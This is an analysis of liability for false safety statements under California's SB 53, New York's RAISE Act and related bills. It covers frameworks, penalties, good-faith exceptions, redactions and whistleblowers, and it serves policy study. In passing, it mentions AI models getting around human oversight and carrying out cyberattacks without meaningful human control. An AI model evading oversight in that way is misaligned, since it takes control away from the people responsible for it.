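# Liability for false safety statements under US state frontier AI laws

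## Frontier AI frameworks and the ways a state can enforce them

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. All three laws rely on safety frameworks that the largest AI companies must write and publish, describing their protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. These companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Each state's attorney general enforces its law.

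The laws apply to few companies. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

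Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test, before releasing any new model, whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model can, the company promises to hold the release until it has added certain safeguards. Some months later the company releases a model. It states in the transparency report, which developers must publish with each new frontier model, that it ran the tests as the framework requires and that the results cleared the model for release. Then someone doubts this, perhaps an employee who watched the team cut the tests short to meet a launch date.

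Under SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. An employee can report what she saw to the attorney general, and the statute protects her from retaliation if her job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents, a short list of serious events, to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but it cannot bring a case.

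### What a framework contains

Developers were publishing frontier AI frameworks before any state required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first issued by the research organisation METR in 2024, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies all set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer commits to new safeguards.

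Two examples show how developers word their thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) quotes one that Anthropic applied in early 2025, which made its stricter safeguards mandatory once a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was met if a model could cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Google's looks more exact, but applying it still requires estimating what an attack costs with and without the model.

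Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. In the 2024 edition, METR found that developers planned to test before deployment, during training and after release, and intended the tests to bring out a model's full capabilities. Developers choose safeguards based on the results. These may restrict what users can get from the model, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The developer then decides whether to release the model. Anthropic went through all of these steps in 2025. In February it warned that its next model might well need the stricter safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

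That example also shows how much judgment a framework leaves to its author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them, partly because the documents are new, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. A state that uses a framework as a legal standard takes on these weaknesses.

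### Three ways to act on a doubtful release

A legislature can give the attorney general three kinds of case, which differ most in what the state has to prove. It can set a safety standard itself, hold the company to the standard the company wrote, or punish false statements about either.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have held developers to a standard set by the state. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), forbade developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also required them to take reasonable care to prevent such harms. To win, the attorney general would have had to show that the danger was real and that the company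 had run an unreasonable risk or taken too little care. In judging care, a court could have considered the quality of the company's safety protocol, how closely the company followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company that fully followed its protocol could still have lost if the protocol was too weak.

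Evidence is the difficulty, because most of the harms in question have not happened and experts disagree about how likely they are. Bommasani and colleagues describe the available methods for testing models as "nascent and ad hoc". A judge would have had to decide what level of risk is reasonable without a settled way to measure it.

To enforce a company's own framework, the attorney general has to prove what the framework required, that the requirement covered the model in question, and that the company did not meet it. The attorney general does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the company said anything false. SB 53 expressly creates this duty to comply, and penalises a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

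Whether a state can show that a developer broke its framework depends on the framework's wording. A company can plainly break the commitment "We will run the following four tests before every release", but it would be hard to break "We conduct appropriate evaluations as part of our release process". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring a developer's protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to check them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, from thresholds to the internal use of models, but has no equivalent rule on objective and checkable wording.

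In a false-statement case, the state must prove that the company made a public statement that was false or misleading, and that it was material, meaning important enough to affect the judgment or conduct of the people it addressed. The quality of the framework does not matter. A company might try to protect itself by saying little, but a large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under the framework. The proof, however, is in test logs and internal messages that the company holds, so employees who come forward are very important.

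The three kinds of case overlap without coinciding, as some variations on the doubtful release make clear.

| What the developer did | Standard set by the state | Duty to follow its own framework | Ban on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a promised test and reported having run it | Breach only if it took too little care or the risk was unreasonable | Breach | Breach, if the claim was material |
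| Skipped the test and openly said so | Breach only if it took too little care or the risk was unreasonable | Breach | No breach |
| Followed a weak framework to the letter, described it accurately, and released a dangerous model | Breach, if the risk was unreasonable | No breach | No breach |
| Ran every test, then knowingly understated the results | Breach only if it took too little care or the risk was unreasonable | No breach, unless the framework promises accurate reporting | Breach, if the understatement was material |

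The third row shows the gap in any law that relies on the company's own document. California and New York can punish a developer for departing from its framework or lying about it, but these powers don't cover a developer that sets itself an easy standard, meets it, and honestly reports doing so.

### The elements of a deception claim

The ban on false statements borrows from the old law of fraud. To win a fraud suit in an American court, a plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant made a statement, that it was false or misleading, that it was material, that the defendant had a guilty state of mind, that the plaintiff relied on the statement, and that the plaintiff suffered harm as a result. A literally true statement can mislead by leaving something out. A guilty state of mind usually means that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

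Most private fraud claims over the doubtful release would fail because the plaintiff could not prove reliance or harm. A customer would have to show that she knew of the company's safety claim, that it influenced her decision to buy, and that she lost money because of it. Few people choose a chatbot based on how it was tested for biological weapons risks. Nobody suffers the harm that the tests are meant to prevent until a catastrophe happens, and most of its victims will never have read the company's report.

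Public enforcers often avoid these requirements because they seek civil penalties or injunctions instead of damages. Damages compensate a person for a loss, so the court must find that a particular person suffered a loss and that the false statement caused it. Civil penalties punish and deter, while injunctions order a company to stop. Neither depends on anyone having believed the statement, so the state can act before there are victims. For example, under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the attorney general can act on a statement that is likely to deceive the public without proving that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California relied on the UCL and public nuisance law in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,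 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which it filed in 2026 against OpenAI over the company's safety practices.

SB 53 follows the same pattern. Its false-statement ban covers materially false or misleading statements and does not mention reliance or harm. The developer's state of mind becomes relevant through an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the exception requires both, an honest but careless company does not qualify. It is harder to predict how a court will test materiality when the audience is the general public. The best guide is California's pelvic mesh litigation against Johnson & Johnson.

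### How California came to rely on the company's own document

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the earlier bill, SB 1047, was more demanding. Besides the ban on unreasonably risky releases, it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also created a Board of Frontier Models to approve state guidance and audit rules. For violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation of this kind would have exceeded $10 million.

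The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

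Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment. The working group published its final report in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but proposed a principle it called "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know their models best, so the state should draw on their knowledge, require them to disclose it, and make sure that someone independent can check their claims.

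The group drew its main warning from the tobacco industry. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while their own privately funded research confirmed the danger. The full record came out decades later, through litigation. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose their internal risk findings and that "transparency alone is insufficient". The second conclusion matters more for a law about false statements, because the tobacco companies' claims were false for years before anyone outside could prove it.

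Wiener's new bill went further on disclosure than on verification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. To answer opponents, the legislature dropped the audits, cut the maximum to $1 million per violation and added the good-faith exception. SB 53 also does not make developers liable for harm that their models cause. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener ended a social media message announcing one round of amendments with the words "No liability". Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry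 group, opposed it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the biggest models, yet SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that narrows its main duties further. The larger change is that the state no longer judges whether a release is too dangerous. The three leaders of the study said in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" trust but verify, which is a fair description. Newsom later signed SB 813, a separate bill on verification, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as a framework for independent organisations to assess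 AI systems. Participation is voluntary.

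## California's SB 53: what it forbids a developer to say and what it makes a developer do

SB 53 makes developers publish certain documents and forbids them to make false statements about catastrophic risk. It also makes the largest developers do what their own frameworks promise, so a developer can break the law without lying. At an Assembly committee hearing less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, Senator Wiener accurately called it "very light touch" and focused on transparency. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, was also accurate in saying it would be the first law to hold AI companies to safety promises they had already made (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

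The main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, and the penalties are in section 22757.15. Both took effect on January 1, 2026.

### The framework and its ten subjects

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework that applies to its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

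1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company
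5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

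None of these items sets a minimum. The thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the developer decides how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. The developer also chooses the tests, the safeguards and how much risk it will accept after applying them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection understood the bill to require an explanation of "whether and how" developers deal with catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the item on outside parties by explaining that it brings them in only when it sees a need. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) similarly contrasts the bill's publication duties with "dictating safety standards".

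The item on standards comes closest to an outside benchmark, but a developer only has to describe how it incorporates standards and need not adopt any particular one. If it promises in its framework to follow a named standard, the duty to comply covers that promise, and the attorney general could then enforce a standard that the legislature did not choose.

The act's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, go further than its duties. The legislature found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and observed that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no later section creates a duty of care or a standard reporting format. Courts must construe the act liberally, which may help the attorney general where the wording is unclear, but a judge can hardly add a numerical threshold to a text that has none.

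The list does prevent a developer from staying silent. A company that had never published anything about the risks of using its own models internally now has to describe its approach and then follow it. Extreme vagueness is also risky. If a framework contained only the sentence "We take the risk of cyberattacks very seriously", the attorney general could argue that it doesn't describe how the company sets or assesses thresholds, and so isn't the document the statute requires. The state therefore has some control over how much a framework covers, but very little over how strict it is.

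Large frontier developers must also review the framework at least once a year, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and other safety steps.

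### The false-statement ban and its good-faith exception

SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A second ban applies only to large frontier developers, because only they must have a framework. It forbids such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with the framework.

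SB 53's ban on false statements is narrow in subject. A company that lies about how it handles users' data, or about its chatbot's effect on teenagers, does not break it, although California's Unfair Competition Law may well apply. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A developer that falsely denied its model would explain a step in making a chemical weapon could argue that published textbooks already contained the explanation.

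The ban does, however, cover statements in any setting, including a blog post, an interview with the chief executive and, on a literal reading, a letter to a state agency.

The good-faith exception covers a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Suppose a chief executive tells a conference that her company has run every test in its framework, because the safety team signed off each test and its head confirmed the list to her that morning. If one of the sign-offs was a mistake, her statement is false, but the company has a good case for the exception. If she believed it only because nobody had told her otherwise, she was still honest, but the company would struggle to show that she was reasonable. SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith. Courts generally expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, which would put the burden on the developer.

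SB 53 also makes it harder for a company's leaders to plead ignorance. A large frontier developer must give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report violations internally. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it. Once a report that staff skipped a test has reached the board, executives who still claim that the company followed its framework will have difficulty defending that claim as reasonable unless they have looked into the report.

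The exception covers only the rules on false statements, because it begins "This subdivision does not apply" and that subdivision contains nothing else. The duty to comply with the framework is elsewhere in the section and has no such exception. A developer that misses a required test through an honest oversight has therefore failed to comply with its framework. The developer's honesty may still affect the amount of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

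### Four triggers for a penalty

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in four situations. The Assembly committee's summary of the bill's enforcement provisions left out one of them, making false statements, and the Senate analysts' summary left out another, failing to report incidents.

| Conduct | Trigger | What the attorney general must prove | Defence |
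|---|---|---|---|
| The developer omits a required subject from its framework, or releases a model without a transparency report | Failure to publish or transmit a "compliant document" | The document was due, and it was missing or lacked required content | No good-faith exception. The developer can show that the missing content was a permitted redaction |
| The developer makes an untrue claim about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | Statement that breaks the false-statement ban | The statement was false or misleading, it was material, and it concerned a subject that the ban covers | Good-faith exception |
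| The developer does not report a critical safety incident | Failure to report an incident | The event met the statutory definition, the developer discovered it, and it did not report within 15 days (24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | No good-faith exception. The developer can dispute that the event qualifies, or show that it met an equivalent federal rule that the Office of Emergency Services had designated |
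| The developer omits a step that its framework requires | Failure to comply with its own framework | The framework required the step for this model, and the developer did not take it | No good-faith exception. The developer can argue that the wording left it a choice |

Only one of the four involves a false statement. A developer can also object that any provision of the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, or where federal law pre-empts it.

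Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and this part of the act provides no other remedy. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Under SB 53 the state can fine a company for skipping a test, but it would need another law, such as the UCL, to make the company run the test or withdraw the model. SB 53 expressly leaves other rights and remedies intact. A different chapter of the act lets employees who are responsible for assessing or managing serious risks sue a frontier developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation.

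SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its penalty section applies only to large ones. For example, a company with $300 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model must publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. The gap dates from the September 2025 amendments, which gave duties to this class of smaller developers but left the penalties for large developers only. The attorney general could still argue that any breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice under the UCL.

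### One skipped test

The developer in the earlier example promised to test every new model for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Suppose that this time it skips the test entirely, but its system card, which serves as the transparency report, contains the sentence "We followed our framework in full."

A developer that skips a test required by its framework violates its duty to comply with that framework. To prove the violation, the attorney general needs only the framework's text and evidence that nobody ran the test.

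The sentence in the system card is another violation if it was material. It falls under both parts of the ban because it concerns both compliance with the framework and the management of catastrophic risk. But the penalty is for making "a statement", which suggests that the sentence counts as one violation, not two.

A third violation is arguable. The system card must summarise the risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework and their results. If the card invents a result for the missing test, or leaves readers to assume one, the attorney general could argue that the card does not comply. The developer would reply that it summarised every assessment it conducted, and that the state was punishing one falsehood twice. This reply has some force. The fourth trigger does not apply, because a skipped test is not a critical safety incident.

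The maximum penalty is therefore $2 million for the two clear violations and $3 million for all three. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest figure at which the penalties apply, $3 million is a little over two days' revenue. For a company with $10 billion, it is less than three hours' revenue. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the total could be higher if the company skipped several tests or repeated the claim in many places.

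Enforcement also costs the state money. The Senate's analysts quoted an estimate by California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, of about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. That included work on incident reports, which the September amendments moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis for the Assembly floor, estimated at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired staff to bring cases. A contested suit over a single skipped test might cost more than it recovered, in which case the attorney general would have to value the precedent or publicity more than the money to bring it.

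If the test were instead missing because an engineer marked it complete by mistake and the company's usual checks did not catch the error, the company would have a fair claim to the good-faith exception for its sentence in the system card. It would still be liable to a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to comply with its framework, because it did not run the test.

If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general can hardly prove that the developer broke the promise or that its statement "We followed our framework" was false. But if the system card states that outside experts tested the model for two weeks and they never saw it, that statement is false even if the framework didn't require outside experts. The ban on false statements therefore adds most to the duty to comply when a developer makes detailed claims about what it did.

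### What changed between July and September 2025

Much of this wording was added in September. The earlier text, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a July 16 hearing, differed on nearly every point that matters to an attorney general. Wiener then negotiated with interested parties, including the governor's administration, and the legislature amended the bill on September 5. The committee approved the new version on September 11 by 12 votes to 1.

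The July text required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail", and to explain what they would do when a model reached each threshold and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. It also required the transparency report to explain why the developer decided to release a model, the limits of the assessments behind that decision, and any constraints the developer had placed on outside evaluators. The enacted version replaces these requirements with a description of the developer's "approach" and a set of summaries.

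A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had two objections to the more detailed version. It argued that a developer should not have to keep using a safeguard it had published if a better one became available, and it compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank putting its camera locations and guards' routines online. The security argument is a good reason to require only general disclosures about how model weights are protected. It is a weaker reason to do the same for thresholds, since several companies already published theirs. A developer that finds a better safeguard can change its framework and publish the change.

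The same revision made the promises more clearly binding. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, but it did not include the words "comply with". Supporters already read it as a duty to follow the protocol, but a company could have argued that it had implemented a protocol even if it occasionally departed from it. The enacted text removes that argument and penalizes non-compliance. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. That is right about audits and the level of detail, but the duty to comply is stronger in the final text than in the July one.

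Industry also got less from the good-faith exception than it had asked for. In July the coalition wanted the ban to cover only statements made "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". That wording would have required the state to prove what a company's staff knew or intended, and it would have protected merely careless companies, which remain liable under the exception as enacted.

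The change to the penalties is usually described as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but the July committee's amendments had tiers:

| Violation | July 2025 maximum | Enacted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
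| Knowing and with such a risk | $1 million, then $10 million for later violations | $1 million |

The lower ceiling benefits only the worst repeat offenders. The maximum rose tenfold for knowingly skipping a test on a model that turned out to be harmless. It rose a hundredfold for an innocent filing error, and the developer lost its 30 days to correct the mistake. This explains why the industry coalition was still complaining in September about a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error" and asking for 60 days to correct violations. The legislature refused. It relied on courts to keep penalties for small errors small by judging severity, but the statute lists no factors to guide them.

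Supporters' main argument was about competition. Anthropic wrote to the Assembly committee that, without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Senator Wiener's office said the bill would create a level playing field by turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 levels the field for disclosure, and it stops a company from quietly abandoning a promise while its rivals keep theirs. But it does not equalise the promises themselves, so a company that publishes a demanding framework has more to comply with, and therefore takes on more legal risk, than a rival with a lenient one.

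### Redactions and the evidence they preserve

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

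Industry groups objected to making developers give reasons for their redactions. The Chamber of Progress argued that even a description of the redacted material might reveal business strategy or weak points. The Chamber of Commerce coalition preferred to leave sensitive information out of the documents entirely. The legislature kept the requirement, and a developer that redacts more than it needs to may not have published a compliant document.

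The five-year rule helps investigators because the published framework may omit part of what the company promised. Suppose the company in the example had redacted the score at which a model fails its biological test. The public could not tell whether a released model had failed, but the attorney general could compare the score in the unredacted text with the test results. The redacted passage is still part of the company's framework, so there is a strong argument that the company has to comply with it too.

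SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information but not to hand it over on request, so the attorney general has to rely on general investigative powers or on discovery in a lawsuit. Destroying the unredacted text is also not one of the four triggers for a penalty, though a court already hearing a case against a developer could hold the destruction against it.

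A bigger weakness is that the rule requires a developer to keep only what it has redacted. Leaving a detail out of a summary is not redaction, so the developer need not keep that detail under this provision. The change from detailed reports to summaries therefore reduced what developers must keep as well as what they must publish. SB 53 also has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to retain risk assessment results. In the case of the skipped test, the unredacted framework would prove exactly what the company had promised, but would not show whether anyone had run the test.

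That evidence has to come from the company's logs or its staff. The act protects employees who manage serious risks if they report a breach of the framework, because the duty to comply with it is part of the chapter whose violations they may report. If such an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Other employees can rely on California's older whistleblower law. The July version also protected contractors, but the September amendments removed them. An outside tester hired by the company who noticed that staff had cancelled the biological test would not have SB 53's protection for reporting it.

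## New York's RAISE Act: from a ban on unsafe release to a published framework

New York rewrote its frontier AI law before it applied to anyone. In June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which closely resembled SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. That version would have let the state punish a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to change it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which borrows most of its wording from SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

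### The bill of June 2025

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the first version of the bill. That version covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it forbade them to deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. Harm caused by a person misusing the model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. An attorney general trying to stop a release would have had to prove much of this about events that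 had not yet happened.

The bill's rules on documents would have been easier to enforce. Before release, a developer had to implement and publish a safety and security protocol, which the bill defined as describing "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the company carried them out. The attorney general could therefore have argued that a weak protocol did not meet the definition.

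The company also had to keep its test results for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could demand the protocol at any time, with only the redactions that federal law required. These rules would have helped greatly with the skipped biological test, because a developer with no record of the test would have had to explain why.

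Hochul objected to the bill's vagueness. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that her signing memorandum warned the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had a point about "unreasonable risk", since there is no agreed way to measure it. The replacement drops that standard instead of making it more specific, and also drops the requirement of "reasonable protections".

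The table compares the first version with the replacement, Senate Bill S8828, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Companies that spent over $100 million on training compute | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
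| Required document | A protocol that describes reasonable protections | A framework that describes in detail how the developer handles ten subjects |
| Following the document | The developer must "implement" it | The developer must "implement" and "comply with" it |
| False statements | Knowing falsehoods and omissions in or about the required documents | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, unless reasonable and in good faith |
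| Records | Test results and the unredacted protocol | Redacted information only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Yes | None under the act itself |

The replacement is stricter on one point. The June bill, like the early drafts of SB 53, did not expressly require compliance with the protocol. The replacement does, and it makes a breach a ground for a penalty.

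The loss of court orders matters less than it appears from the table, because New York's Executive Law has long let the attorney general ask a judge to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and the RAISE Act leaves other remedies intact. However, a single breach might not be enough for such a suit.

### What the attorney general now has to prove

The June bill barred a developer from "knowingly" making false statements, but an employee who writes a false statement may not know it is false. For example, an engineer might cut a test short, and a colleague who is unaware of this might write "we completed all required tests." To win, the attorney general would have had to show that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's knew the claim was false, and courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees know.

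Under the replacement, the attorney general must first show that the statement was false or misleading, and that it was material. The company can then invoke the good-faith exception. New York's act, like California's, does not specify who must prove good faith. If a court puts the burden on the company, the company must produce the sign-offs and messages that made its claim reasonable, which the state would otherwise struggle to find. Even if the attorney general bears the burden, the task is easier than before. The exception requires both honesty and reasonableness, so the state can defeat it by showing that nobody checked the claim.

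The removal of "omissions" helps developers. For example, a developer might run twelve tests for its transparency report, find in one that the model gives real help with a pathogen, and describe only the other eleven. The June bill would have covered this directly if the developer left the result out knowingly. Now the attorney general must find a statement that the omission makes misleading. "Our assessments found no significant uplift" would qualify, but a bare list of eleven results might not.

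That example also has a second route to liability, as in California. A report that leaves out a result arguably does not comply with the act, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that violation. The missing word therefore matters most where the act prescribes less content. For example, a framework might describe a safeguard accurately but not mention that the company's own testers have already defeated it. The attorney general would then have to argue that the description implied the safeguard worked.

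Two smaller changes also affect liability, one probably narrowing it and the other widening it. The June bill prohibited "false or materially misleading" statements, so a knowing lie broke the law even if it was trivial. The replacement prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements, which most naturally requires the attorney general to prove materiality for lies too. But the June bill covered only statements in or about the required documents, while the replacement covers anything a frontier developer states about catastrophic risk from its models, including in interviews.

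Overall, the new rule makes it easier for the state to act against careless companies but harder to act against companies that make no statements. The rule is also harder to enforce than it looks, because companies no longer have to keep the test records that would prove a statement false.

### What still differs from California

California and New York require frameworks covering the same ten subjects, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* keeps New York's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two required frameworks as identical despite this difference.

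"In detail" strengthens the attorney general's argument against an empty framework. A company that writes only "We conduct appropriate evaluations as part of our release process" has described an approach of sorts, but it has not described in detail how it assesses a threshold. "Handles" calls for an account of present practice, so a framework that describes a testing programme the company does not yet have could be a false statement on the day it is published. No court has interpreted either term, and a judge might find little difference from California's law.

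New York's wording may also matter in California. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to meet New York's more demanding instruction. Once the detail is in the framework, California can penalise the company for not following it.

New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. For the developer that skipped a test and then stated "We followed our framework in full", California's maximum for the two clear violations is $2 million. New York's would be $4 million if the false sentence counts as a "subsequent" violation, or $2 million if "subsequent" refers only to violations after a court has found one. The act does not define the term.

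New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by fees on large frontier developers. The office may make rules to implement the act, whereas California's responsible agency has no such broad power, according to DWT. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore restore some of the evidence that the rewriting removed, for instance by requiring developers to publish more about their tests.

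Developers must report critical safety incidents to this office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office must consider passing the reports to the attorney general. Large developers must also register with the office. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration opened on November 10, 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way.

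As Morrison Foerster points out, New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own. However, the state's Labor Law already protects workers, including independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. An outside tester who saw staff cancel the biological test may be safer reporting it under New York law than under SB 53.

### Senate Bill S10456 and the missing minimum

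Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the replacement, introduced another bill, S10456, on May 15, 2026. It would order the new office to adopt regulations by July 1, 2028 that require frameworks to meet minimum standards "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). The office would have to consider industry practice, other jurisdictions' laws, and national and international standards. It would consult the attorney general, academics, civil society and developers, and review the rules every year.

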